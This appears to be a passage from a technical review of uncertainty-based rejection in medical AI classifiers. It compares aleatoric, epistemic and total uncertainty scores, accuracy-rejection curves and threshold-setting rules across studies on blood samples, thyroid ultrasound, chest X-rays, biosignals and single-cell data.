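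Let *p*ᵐ be the probability of clumping from member *m* of the first ensemble, *p̄* the average of these probabilities, and *s*ᵐ the probability from member *m* of the second ensemble. The scores are

epistemic = (1/*M*) Σₘ (*p*ᵐ − *p̄*)²,

aleatoric = (1/*M*) Σₘ *s*ᵐ(1 − *s*ᵐ),

and total uncertainty is their sum. With two classes, each formula gives half the corresponding Brier measure, which doesn't affect the order of the cases. But because the two parts come from different ensembles, the sum is not the uncertainty of any single averaged prediction, and the theoretical argument for ranking by total uncertainty doesn't strictly apply.

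In the second task, the networks outline two parts of the optic nerve in photographs of the retina. They reject individual pixels instead of whole patients, and the curve plots the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, from 0 to 1. The third task is to answer multiple-choice questions about medical research. The table gives the area between the ideal and actual curves, in thousandths, for rejection rates up to 80%. A smaller area is better.

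| Task | Aleatoric only | Total | Epistemic only | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumping in blood samples | 2.58 | 2.18 | 4.89 | 2.14 |
| Outlines in retinal photographs | 19.21 | 6.45 | 9.72 | 6.04 |
| Medical questions | 103.12 | 100.85 | 111.27 | 100.58 |

For the blood samples, total uncertainty has a negligible practical advantage over aleatoric uncertainty. Dividing the areas by 0.8 gives an average shortfall in accuracy of 0.32 percentage points for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.27 for total. For the retinal outlines, the average shortfall in overlap is 0.024 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.008 with total, so the epistemic part matters a great deal there.

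The expert votes improved the ranking of the blood samples much more than the choice between aleatoric and total uncertainty did. When the first ensemble supplied both parts, the area for total uncertainty was 4.28. Taking the aleatoric part from the second ensemble reduced it to 2.18 and raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.900 to 0.942. Even alone, the aleatoric score trained on expert votes did better than the first ensemble's total uncertainty. However, Khalin and colleagues give no aleatoric-only result for the first ensemble, which is the kind most developers would have to use because they have only one label per image.

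The results also depended on the experts' accuracy. When the aleatoric part came directly from one expert's answers, the area ranged from 2.49 for the most accurate expert to 6.64 for the least accurate. With all six experts it was 2.37, only slightly better than with the most accurate one alone.

The best weighted sums gave the epistemic part two to four times the weight of the aleatoric part. Equal weights would be best if both estimates were correct, so the epistemic estimates may have been too small. The extra weight improved the area by 2% or less for the blood samples and the questions, and by about 6% for the retinal outlines. Khalin and colleagues recommend equal weights because the best weighting depends on the task and has no theoretical basis.

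### Retinal and skin images

*CUPID* (2026) describes an add-on that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for a single network. It tests how well each score finds errors on two collections, retinal images for detecting glaucoma and images of skin lesions. The aleatoric score did best on the glaucoma images, with an AUROC of 0.870 (errors as the positives) and an AU-ARC of 0.982. The epistemic score did best on the skin lesions, with an AUROC of 0.855 and an AU-ARC of 0.953. The paper's explanation is that different sources of uncertainty dominate in the two collections, and that the skin images are more diverse.

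The same two scores gave very different results at detecting unfamiliar images. Wizwand's *OOD Detection on PAPILA*, a web page that collects published benchmark results, lists an AUROC of 0.877 for the epistemic score and 0.379 for the aleatoric score on PAPILA, another collection of retinal images. Because unfamiliar images are the positives and 0.379 is below 0.5, a classifier that declined cases with high aleatoric scores would keep unfamiliar images more readily than familiar ones.

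However, PostNet, another method on the same list, shows the opposite pattern, with 0.638 for its aleatoric score and 0.577 for its epistemic score. CUPID's large gap may therefore come more from how it computes its scores than from a general difference between the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Thyroid nodules

Confidence was better than disagreement at finding errors on thyroid ultrasound. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), Sadib, Mukit and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks to tell malignant nodules from benign ones. Their 5,000 images came from a public collection in which 71% of the nodules are malignant. They divided the images into five parts and tested each part with an ensemble that had not trained on it. Average accuracy was 88.8%.

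They ranked the images by three scores. One was based on the highest averaged probability, which gives the same order as total uncertainty when there are two classes. The other two, mutual information and the variance of the members' probabilities, measure disagreement. The last column of the table shows the normalised AURC described earlier, calculated using their average accuracy, where 0 is an ideal ranking and 1 is a random one.

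| Score | AU-ARC (higher is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) | Normalised AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top averaged probability | 0.969 | 0.023 | 0.23 |
| Variance of the members' probabilities | 0.964 | 0.026 | 0.28 |
| Mutual information | 0.955 | 0.030 | 0.37 |

The order was the same in each of the five parts. It was also the same under the AUGRC, so a few confident errors at the top of the ranking do not explain the order.

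Variance probably did better because mutual information gives extra weight to disagreement when predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1, but with two classes, the images most likely to be misclassified are those with an average predicted probability near 0.5.

Sadib and colleagues also ranked images by a single network's top probability, which gave an average AU-ARC of 0.968. This was almost as good as ranking by the top probability of the five-network ensemble, and clearly better than ranking by the ensemble's mutual information, which measures disagreement among its networks.

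The five ensemble members disagreed very little, perhaps because they all started from the same pretrained weights. In every part of the test, about 80% of the images that Sadib and colleagues used to set thresholds had a mutual information of 0.011 or less, out of a maximum of 0.693 for two classes. Aleatoric and total uncertainty would probably have given similar curves, then, but the study reports no curve for aleatoric uncertainty.

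Sadib and colleagues then applied a fixed ensemble to 614 images from a second collection. Its AUROC for telling malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.938 to 0.787. Its members also disagreed more, with about 80% of the new images exceeding the median mutual information of the original ones. Image preparation may explain part of the change, because the two collections marked the nodules differently and the researchers had to crop the images in different ways. They did not compare the three scores on the second collection.

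### Recordings of the heart, brain and muscles

The review of biosignal classifiers by de Jong and colleagues covers 53 papers, mostly on electrical recordings of the heart, brain, eyes and muscles. In 34% of them, the researchers used uncertainty to reject difficult cases. Only one paper compared scores for rejection. On several datasets, rejecting by the average class probability improved accuracy more than rejecting by the variance of the probabilities. Total uncertainty also did better than epistemic uncertainty in the thyroid study and on the lymph node slides that Wang and colleagues tested.

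In another paper in the review, Milanes-Hermosilla and colleagues compared scores by how well they separated right from wrong labels. The margin of confidence did best, ahead of mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction and the variance. It is the gap between an ensemble member's probability for the ensemble's label and its highest probability for any other label, averaged over the members. De Jong and colleagues caution that the ranking needs replication with other data and methods.

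The review says that total uncertainty should in theory be best for rejection, because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both contribute to errors. But an estimate of one alone can work better in practice, so the review recommends testing aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty each time. Only one of the 53 papers used the standard set of three entropy measures. The review also notes that many papers don't justify their choice of score or don't fully specify it.

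Another paper in the review shows that testing an uncertainty score by how well it detects errors can understate how good the score is. Its classifier still guessed some heart recordings correctly after heavy noise was added to them. High uncertainty is appropriate for a lucky guess, but an AUROC with errors as the positives penalises it.

In their review, De Jong and colleagues also warn against using aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to decide what happens to a rejected patient. Van Gorp and colleagues, who work on sleep recordings, had proposed that a clinician should look again at cases with high epistemic uncertainty, while cases with high aleatoric uncertainty need a new recording. De Jong and colleagues consider this infeasible with current methods because each estimate is also affected by the other kind of uncertainty. A patient with a good recording could be sent for a new one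 only because the classifier was trained on too few similar patients.

### Ultrasound of the neck

In a study of neck ultrasound, one method was better at detecting unfamiliar images and another was better at finding errors. In *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on images of the carotid arteries to tell patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease from those at low risk. They had 1,378 images from 689 patients and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

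One classifier used dropout with 110 passes per image. The other was an ensemble of three networks of different designs. Its uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction, which is total uncertainty. Sarafi and colleagues also tested both classifiers on 87 carotid images from another hospital and on 780 breast ultrasound images, to which neither label applies. Every number in the table is an AUROC.

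| Test | Positives | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting risk, original collection | High-risk patients | 0.595 | 0.649 |
| Predicting risk after rejecting uncertain images | High-risk patients | 0.647 | 0.755 |
| Predicting risk, other hospital | High-risk patients | 0.626 | 0.467 |
| Finding errors, original collection | Errors | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Finding errors, other hospital | Errors | 0.547 | 0.445 |
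| Detecting images from the other hospital | Unfamiliar images | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Detecting breast images | Unfamiliar images | 0.959 | 0.764 |

Dropout was much better at detecting breast images, and the ensemble was much better at finding errors on familiar patients. The abstract describes the ensemble's gain from rejection as a 16.49% accuracy improvement. Within rounding, this matches the relative rise in the AUROC for predicting risk, from 0.6485 to 0.7554, so it does not appear to measure accuracy. The same calculation for dropout gives 8.7%.

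The difference between recognising unfamiliar images and finding errors was even clearer on the images from the other hospital. Both methods recognised these images as unfamiliar fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.79. But dropout was barely better than chance at finding errors among them, and the ensemble was worse than chance because its uncertainty tended to be lower for wrong labels than for right ones. Declining to classify the most uncertain of these patients would therefore not have improved accuracy on the rest.

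The study cannot show that dropout was responsible for the better detection. The dropout classifier used a different network design from the three in the ensemble, and the researchers kept its image features fixed but trained the ensemble's networks in full. They also don't state how they turned the dropout passes into an uncertainty score. The gains from rejection are hard to compare because the paper doesn't report how many images each method rejected. The two hospitals' collections also define high risk differently. The original collection used cardiovascular events at the start or within three years, while the other used symptoms or a severely narrowed artery, so some of the errors at the second hospital may come from the change in definition rather than from differences in the images.

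### Ultrasound in pregnancy

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, kept the network design fixed and found a similar split. Their main classifier labels the part of a fetus shown in an ultrasound image as abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They trained it on images from one collection of 8,963 images. They trained three other classifiers on the same images to predict the scanner, the type of image and the mother's body mass index group.

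They trained five models for each combination of the four tasks and eight uncertainty methods, 160 in total. The methods included the entropy of a single network's output, dropout, a lightweight ensemble, two scores based on the density of image features, and networks trained to predict their own chance of error.

Some of the unfamiliar images showed the same four body parts but came from another site or from African clinics with less advanced scanners. For these, uncertainty about the scanner was the best detector with almost every method. The rest showed other parts of the fetus, for which all four labels are wrong. When these images came from the original collection, uncertainty about the body part was by far the best detector. When they came from the other site, uncertainty about the scanner was slightly better, perhaps because some of the images came from different ultrasound probes.

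Wong and colleagues then drew accuracy-rejection curves for the main classifier on the images from the other site and the African clinics, ranking the images by the uncertainty scores from each of the four types of classifier. The scanner classifiers, which had been best at detecting that these images were unfamiliar, gave smaller areas under the curve than the body-part classifiers. The main classifier's labels were the same each time, so the areas were smaller because the scanner classifiers' scores put the images in a worse order for rejection.

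To explain their results, Wong and colleagues suggest that a change of dataset does not necessarily make the classifier fail. Training a classifier to recognise scanners also doesn't require it to learn which views of the abdomen resemble the chest. The study doesn't compare aleatoric with total uncertainty, and its scores from single networks cannot separate the two.

### From everyday photographs to realistic changes

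Early tests used unfamiliar images that were very easy to distinguish from medical ones. Leibig and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, used dropout to decide which retinal images a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, should refer to a doctor. They used everyday photographs as unfamiliar inputs. A street scene looks nothing like a retina, so a score that detects street scenes could still miss a retina with a disease that isn't one of the classifier's classes. Later studies used images that a clinic might receive, such as those from the other hospital in the carotid study.

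An earlier comparison found ensembles best at detecting changed inputs in tabular data, but it used only one tabular dataset and changed the inputs by randomly altering entries. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) used medical data and groups of patients chosen for clinical reasons. Ensembles' uncertainty estimates still correlated most strongly with performance on the ordinary test data, but they were poor at flagging patients from outside the training domain. Methods designed to detect novelty seemed better suited to that.

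*Trust Issues* (2020) extended these tests to two large sets of intensive-care records, using classifiers that predict whether a patient will die. The unfamiliar inputs included new patient groups, changes in clinical protocol and corrupted data. The paper concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs in such records. These results and those of the carotid and fetal ultrasound studies show the same division between the two purposes in different kinds of medical data.

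*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses rejection curves to compare several ensembles on medical images under a change of distribution. It follows a procedure by Mehrtens and colleagues, who tested uncertainty methods on tissue slides under such a change in 2023. Each ensemble predicts a set of possible probabilities, and cases are rejected by epistemic uncertainty alone. The paper's own method gave the best curve. With another method, CreDE, accuracy fell as more cases were rejected, which means the classifier was rejecting correct predictions in preference to errors.

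To compare ensembles with different accuracies, the paper also plots the relative improvement

(*A*(*r*) − *A*(0)) / (1 − *A*(0)),

where *A*(*r*) is the accuracy at rejection rate *r*. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% and raising it from 96% to 98% both give 0.5. Random rejection gives an expected value of zero at every rate. The adjustment doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because an ensemble with fewer errors can reach the maximum of 1 by declining fewer cases. Since the paper ranks only by epistemic uncertainty, its curves also cannot show whether total or aleatoric uncertainty would have avoided the fall in accuracy.

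### Cells, genes and viruses

Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and use a classifier to name each cell's type. They regularly encounter types that were not in the classifier's training data. *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2019) trained classifiers on cells from one tissue, such as the pancreas, and tested them on cells from another, such as the brain. Any label would be wrong, so an ideal classifier would reject every cell.

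Two methods, scmapcluster and scPred, rejected nearly all the cells in each of four such tests. Two others, scmapcell and a support vector machine with a reject option, were usually among the best but failed when trained on mouse pancreas and tested on mouse brain. They labelled every brain cell they didn't reject as a beta cell, the type that makes insulin.

Uncertainty has also helped when inputs differ less sharply from the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Atlas-Level Cell Type Transfer* (2022) studied classifiers that transfer labels from a large reference collection of cells to new data from the same tissue. Models that estimate their uncertainty were more robust and could help identify cell types missing from the reference collection.

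*Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option* (2024) used accuracy-rejection curves to examine classifiers that can give a partial answer, such as labelling a cell an immune cell when the exact type is uncertain. Partial answers preserved much more information than rejecting the whole label. The effect of rejection varied considerably with the classifier and the dataset, so the paper recommends drawing the curve for each new combination.

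*Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* (2025) handles unfamiliar and ambiguous cells in separate steps rather than with one score. It first tests whether each cell belongs to the same distribution as the reference cells and sets aside those that don't. It then gives each remaining cell a set of possible labels, which is larger when the classifier is less certain. This approach doesn't need to divide a prediction's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

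Sometimes the unfamiliar inputs have no correct labels, so a researcher can test whether a model detects them but can't draw an accuracy-rejection curve for them. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) trained models on human DNA sequences and then gave them viral ones. Uncertainty rose with dropout, an ensemble and a Bayesian neural network, and it rose most in the Bayesian network. But a large average increase is only useful if the viral scores don't overlap too much with the human ones, so the paper also measures detection, with the viral sequences as the positives.

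The clearest advantage for epistemic uncertainty comes from a study of models that predict numbers instead of classes. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (2026) uses gene activity to predict how strongly a drug affects cancer cells. When the researchers shifted the inputs slightly, the epistemic part of an ensemble's uncertainty was among the scores that changed most, while aleatoric estimates changed much less. The largest real change was a switch to a different technology for measuring gene activity, which every model detected except a single network with only an aleatoric estimate.

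The result may not carry over to diagnosis, because a classifier's aleatoric score often rises on unfamiliar images. A network that predicts numbers can have a separate output for aleatoric uncertainty, and that output need not change when the input becomes unfamiliar.

### Results at a single threshold

Many medical papers report results at one rejection rate instead of drawing an accuracy-rejection curve. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a vision-language model on 1,000 brain scans. The study rejected a prediction if the model's top probability was below 0.6 or its entropy was above 1.0. This rule rejected 18 predictions, 12 of which were wrong. Accuracy was 96.6% on all the scans and 97.8% on the 982 that remained.

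Withholding 18 predictions at random would have left the expected accuracy unchanged, and withholding 18 errors would have raised it to 98.4%, so the rule achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement. It still missed 22 of the 34 errors. Alshamlan had not kept the individual probabilities and so could not draw the full curve. This one result is compatible with an AUROC for finding errors anywhere from 0.351 to 0.996, so it can't show whether the score ranks the remaining cases well or worse than chance. It also comes from one network, for which aleatoric and total uncertainty are the same.

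According to Alshamlan, papers on medical imaging often don't report how many cases the classifier rejected to reach a given accuracy. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* similarly reports that studies of ensembles for cervical screening usually give accuracy and sometimes calibration, but rarely what happens when the classifier refers cases to a doctor.

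### Results and missing comparisons

The table lists the main comparisons.

| Study and cases | Scores or methods compared | Purpose tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalin and colleagues, blood samples, retinal outlines, medical questions | Aleatoric, epistemic, total | Errors | Total best in all three, by very little on blood samples |
| *CUPID*, glaucoma and skin lesions | Aleatoric, epistemic | Errors | Aleatoric best on glaucoma, epistemic best on skin |
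| Wizwand, retinal images | Aleatoric, epistemic | Unfamiliar | CUPID: epistemic 0.877, aleatoric 0.379; PostNet: aleatoric slightly better |
| Sadib and colleagues, thyroid nodules | Total, two epistemic scores | Errors | Total best (AU-ARC 0.969) |
| Wang and colleagues, lymph node slides from new scanners | Total, epistemic | Errors | Total slightly better for the ensemble (0.966 against 0.959) |
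| de Jong and colleagues, one reviewed paper on biosignals | Average probability, variance | Errors | Average probability better |
| Sarafi and colleagues, carotid arteries | Dropout, ensemble | Both | Ensemble better for errors on familiar patients, dropout for breast images |
| Wong and colleagues, fetal ultrasound | Eight methods, four types of classifier | Both | Scanner classifiers detect new scanners best but give worse rejection curves |
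| *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, patient data | Ensembles, novelty detectors | Both | Ensembles best at tracking performance but poor at detecting unfamiliar patients |
| *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, gene activity | Epistemic, aleatoric | Unfamiliar | Epistemic more responsive (predicting numbers, not classes) |

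Total uncertainty was better than epistemic uncertainty at finding errors in most of the direct comparisons. There is much less evidence comparing total with aleatoric uncertainty. That evidence comes from Khalin and colleagues, whose aleatoric score needs several expert opinions per training case, and it doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs.

The missing test would rank the same patients by the aleatoric and the total uncertainty of a single ensemble trained on ordinary diagnoses. The patients would include some from a new scanner and some with diseases not on the classifier's list. Counting mislabelled familiar patients and retained unfamiliar ones separately at each rejection rate would show where any difference between the two curves came from. The ensemble's members would need to disagree more than those in the thyroid study did, or the two rankings would be nearly identical.

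## How does a ranking become a rule for which cases not to classify?

A clinic turns a ranking into a rule by choosing a threshold. The classifier then declines every case with a higher uncertainty score and labels the rest. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the result of every threshold, and the area under it averages over all of them, but a clinic uses only one at a time.

### Targets, costs and percentiles

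The most direct method is to set a target accuracy or rejection rate and read the threshold off a curve for validation cases, which are labelled cases not used in training. For the ten images in the earlier table, rejecting the two least certain would meet a target of 85% accuracy.

A hospital may have both targets, and no threshold may meet both. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE*, choose the threshold τ that minimises

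*w*₁ × max(0, target accuracy − *A*(τ)) + *w*₂ × |target rejection rate − *R*(τ)| + *w*₃ × *E*(τ),

where *A* is accuracy on the retained cases, *R* is the rejection rate, *E* is the calibration error, and the weights *w* express what the hospital cares about most. They aimed for 99% accuracy and 5% rejection on twelve collections of medical images. On one set of chest X-rays, an ensemble of five reached 99.75% accuracy with 4.3% declined. On a set of head scans it reached only 92.9% with 6.7% declined. Those percentages fit a test set of 30 images, of which the classifier declined two and labelled 26 of the other 28 correctly. With so few images, one more error would lower the accuracy by more than three percentage points, so a threshold chosen on a validation set of that size would be little better than a guess.

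The cases used to set the threshold should not also be used to test it, because the threshold will partly fit the peculiarities of those cases. *Slideflow*, a software package for analysing microscope slides of tissue, avoids this overlap by setting its thresholds through nested cross-validation within the training data.

A second method compares the cost of a referral with the cost of an error. Chow's rule does this with one cost for every error, but a missed disease usually costs more than a false alarm. Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026), in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, built a classifier that reads a patient's notes and predicts whether a doctor would suspect HIV. To score its decisions, they set the cost of a missed patient at 1 and of a false alarm at 0.5. A referral costs 0.5 if the patient is a suspected case and 0.25 if not. If *p* is the probability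 that the patient is a suspected case, the expected costs are

- negative label: *p*
- positive label: 0.5 × (1 − *p*)
- referral: 0.5 × *p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*).

The third cost is the average of the first two, so with correct probabilities a referral never has a lower expected cost than the better label. A hospital that accepted these costs would have no reason to refer any case.

Morales-Sánchez and colleagues also tried costs for a hospital with more resources: 0.25 for a false alarm, 0.25 for referring a suspected case and 0.1 for referring anyone else. Referral then has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 0.12 and 0.375, so the classifier should refer a patient with a probability of 0.2 and give a positive label to one with 0.5. But total uncertainty peaks at 0.5, so a threshold on it would refer the second patient before the first. When errors have unequal costs, a threshold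 on total uncertainty may therefore not give the lowest expected cost, even if every probability is right.

The third method needs no labels or costs. The developer computes the uncertainty of many familiar cases and sets the threshold at a high percentile. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) did this with records of COVID-19 patients in Mexico, updating a neural network with each quarter's data. For every training period, the study measured epistemic uncertainty with dropout and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. It then tested the network on other periods. Cases below the threshold had a consistently higher macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes), which hardly changed over time. The cases above the threshold included most of the errors.

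A percentile threshold fixes only the share of familiar cases that the classifier declines. If exactly 5% of the later patients had exceeded the threshold, they could have included most of the errors only if fewer than 10% of all labels were wrong. If the error rate was higher and the flagged patients still included most of the errors, the network must have flagged more than 5%, and the hospital would have had more cases to review than the percentile suggests.

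### The same threshold after a shift

A fixed threshold can keep the same rejection rate while accuracy falls, so monitoring the rejection rate alone would not reveal the problem. Suppose the threshold retains 95% of familiar patients and the classifier labels 96% of those correctly. Then 100 of the next 1,000 patients have a new disease. If the classifier is as confident about them as about everyone else, it still rejects 5% of patients, but it mislabels all 95 of the new patients it retains, and accuracy on the retained patients drops to 86%.

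The opposite happened in the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues. Their rule first sends a nodule to a radiologist if the ensemble's mutual information is above a threshold. For the remaining nodules, it recommends a needle biopsy if the probability of malignancy is high, suggests no biopsy if it is low, and sends those in between to the radiologist too. With the same thresholds, 31% of the images went to review in the original collection and 84% in the second. This was cautious, given how much worse the classifier performed on the second collection, but a department staffed to review 31% of images would have received 2.7 times the work it expected.

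A label's reliability can change even if the images look the same. In the original collection, 71% of the nodules were malignant, far more than in most clinics. Sadib and colleagues recalculated how often a biopsy recommendation would be right if the proportion of malignant nodules changed but the classifier's error rates for malignant and benign nodules stayed the same. About 95% of the recommendations would be for malignant nodules if 70% of all nodules were malignant, but only 29% would be if 5% were.

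One response is to keep resetting the threshold, as the COVID-19 study did for each training period. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) cites early work on drifting data in which a fixed threshold brought no significant improvement. Resetting a percentile threshold requires only new images, but restoring a target accuracy requires diagnoses for a sample of the new patients.

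### One threshold per disease

A classifier that looks for several diseases may need a different threshold for each. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, trained a network to report four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion), fluid in the lungs (oedema) and consolidation. For each finding, they collected the entropies of correctly classified images and tried percentiles from the 75th to the 95th as thresholds. They kept the threshold that gave the highest AUROC for detecting the finding in the retained images, with the rejection rate limited to 25% by default.

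| Collection | Entropy thresholds | Rejection rates | Findings with a lower AUROC after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.9% to 3.0% | none of 4 |
| PadChest | 0.58 to 0.69 | 15% to 36% | 1 of 4 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0.58 to 0.68 | 25% to 46% | 3 of 4 |

The maximum entropy for a yes-or-no finding is 0.693, so an entropy threshold of 0.69 rejects only cases with predicted probabilities between about 0.46 and 0.54. A threshold of 0.58 rejects all cases between 0.27 and 0.73. Six of the twelve rejection rates on the evaluation images were above the 25% limit. For consolidation in the NIH collection, the network rejected 43% of the images, and the AUROC still fell from 0.733 to 0.680.

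Aperstein and colleagues suggest that rare findings lead to more rejection, but in their own results effusion, one of the two common findings, had the highest rejection rate in all three collections. They also accept an image if the network is confident about at least one of the four findings. A confident "no oedema" would be enough to keep an image even if the network was completely uncertain about effusion. A clinic would do better to decide separately for each finding whether to decline to classify it. The study describes a shared threshold as an alternative but gives no results comparing the two.

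### One threshold or two gates

All these rules compare one score with one threshold. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe a common recipe, which they call reject-or-classify, that uses the epistemic score. If the score is above the threshold, often the 95th percentile of scores for familiar cases, the classifier declines to classify the case. Otherwise it assigns a class, however ambiguous the case is.

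They make three criticisms of the method. It keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate, so the classifier may reject an image that is easy to label or label an unfamiliar one. Its decision is all or nothing, so a case just above the threshold is treated as certainly unfamiliar, just as an unrelated photograph would be. It also cannot correct a poorly scaled epistemic score. Their extra "none of these" output addresses these points by dividing the total probability between unfamiliarity and the listed classes.

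Another option is to add a second gate, so that the classifier labels a case only if its aleatoric and epistemic scores are both low. Suppose there are two diagnoses, and the choice is between a single threshold of 0.55 on total entropy and two gates at 0.40. A patient with 0.35 of aleatoric and 0.30 of epistemic uncertainty passes both gates, but the total of 0.65 is above the single threshold. A patient with 0.45 of aleatoric and 0.02 of epistemic uncertainty fails the first gate, but the total of 0.47 is below the single threshold. By the ensemble's estimate, the first patient is more likely to be mislabelled, yet the two-gate rule labels that patient and rejects the second. If the ensemble's probabilities are reliable, two gates are therefore worse than a single threshold on total uncertainty for finding errors among familiar cases.

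A second gate is more useful if it measures something that total uncertainty misses. The HIV classifier, for example, has separate gates for ambiguity and unfamiliarity. The first uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, provided new patients resemble those used for calibration. The classifier declines to classify a patient unless the set has exactly one label. The second gate uses Mahalanobis distance. Because suspected patients vary more than others, each class has several centres and its own threshold, set at the 99th percentile of distances for correctly classified validation patients.

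Morales-Sánchez and colleagues compared this rule with each gate alone and with a single uncertainty threshold, using records from a hospital in Madrid. The F2 score combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

| Rule | Coverage | F2 on retained patients | 95% interval for F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single uncertainty threshold | 99.3% | 0.824 | 0.777 to 0.866 |
| Unfamiliarity gate only | 98.8% | 0.831 | 0.785 to 0.872 |
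| Ambiguity gate only | 92.6% | 0.902 | 0.875 to 0.926 |
| Both gates | 91.3% | 0.913 | 0.888 to 0.935 |

Morales-Sánchez and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that both gates are necessary. The single threshold rejected 0.7% of patients and the two gates rejected 8.7%, so the two gates' higher F2 may come from rejecting more patients. A fair test would compare the rules at the same rejection rate. Most of the gain also came from the ambiguity gate. Adding the other gate raised F2 by only 0.011, well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

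*DEGRE* replaces the gates with a small network trained on validation cases to predict when the ensemble is wrong. Its two inputs are the top averaged probability and the entropy of the average prediction. Nguyen Hong and colleagues call the second input disagreement, but it is total uncertainty, which is just as high when all members give the same uncertain prediction. With two diagnoses, both inputs depend only on the top probability, so a network that learned to decline the least confident cases first would rank cases in the same order as the top probability alone. The reported 68% average reduction in AURC therefore needs another explanation on such tasks, perhaps the unequal weights the method can give ensemble members.

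*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) proposes using conformal sets alone to sort brain scans. One label means automatic triage, several labels mean the scan is ambiguous, and an empty set means it is flagged as unfamiliar. But the size of the set may not show whether a case is ambiguous or unfamiliar. Suppose there are two diagnoses and the set includes each one whose probability reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, the ambiguous mole (0.55 and 0.45) gets both labels. With a cutoff of 0.6, it gets none and would be flagged as unfamiliar. An unlisted disease that the classifier confidently calls a mole gets one label under either cutoff.

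### Where declined patients go

Separate gates for ambiguous and unfamiliar cases would be most useful if the two needed different care, such as a new measurement for an ambiguous case and a specialist's review for an unfamiliar one. Van Gorp, Huijben and colleagues (2022), in *Certainty about uncertainty in sleep staging*, explain this distinction for sleep recordings, on which human scorers agree only 82.6% of the time.

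Clinicians appear to want AI systems to treat ambiguous cases differently from unfamiliar ones. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs. For ambiguous cases, the clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options. When the system had seen too few similar cases, their preference shifted towards no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues support withholding the recommendation in such cases because doctors tend to defer to a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong.

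Current estimates don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty reliably enough to choose a patient's care this way. In an alternative included in the review by de Jong and colleagues, Larsen and colleagues propose a heart scan whenever a classifier of electrical heart recordings is uncertain, whatever the reason. This needs only total uncertainty, and the scan provides information that the recording lacks.

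### Sick patients among the declined

Accuracy on the retained cases can rise because the classifier declined to classify nearly everyone who is ill. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. The classifier detects 12 of them and raises 30 false alarms, so its accuracy is 96.2%. It then declines to classify the 30 false alarms and 18 of the sick patients, including the 12 it had detected. It labels all 952 remaining patients healthy, including the two who are sick. Accuracy rises to 99.8%, although the classifier no longer detects any cases of the disease.

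Fischer and Wollstadt propose plotting precision and recall against the share of cases retained. With TP, FP and FN as the true positives, false positives and false negatives among the retained cases,

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN).

In the example, recall falls from 0.60 to 0, and precision becomes undefined because the classifier labels none of the remaining cases positive. Fischer and Wollstadt tested the curves on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. When the classifier retained few patients, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell. Even when it retained at least 80% of patients, the recall curve had a different shape from the accuracy curve.

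These curves still leave out the declined patients. If the classifier declined 19 of the 20 sick patients and correctly labelled the last, its recall on the retained patients would be 1. A clinic therefore also needs to know what share of sick patients the classifier declines, which Morales-Sánchez and colleagues report. At their strictest setting, the HIV classifier had an F2 of 0.982 on retained patients but referred a third of all suspected cases. *CURA* (2026), which predicts clinical risks with language models, instead plots the number of missed events per 1,000 patients handled automatically.

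*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* gives an example in which a classifier was tested on images of the digestive tract taken at a different resolution from its training images. Keeping only the quarter of images with the most certain predictions raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. Among these, the classifier recognised 98.5% of the normal images but missed 39% of the abnormal ones.

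### Unequal rejection across patient groups

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom rejection makes matters worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this on five datasets, including chest X-rays of patients with and without fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

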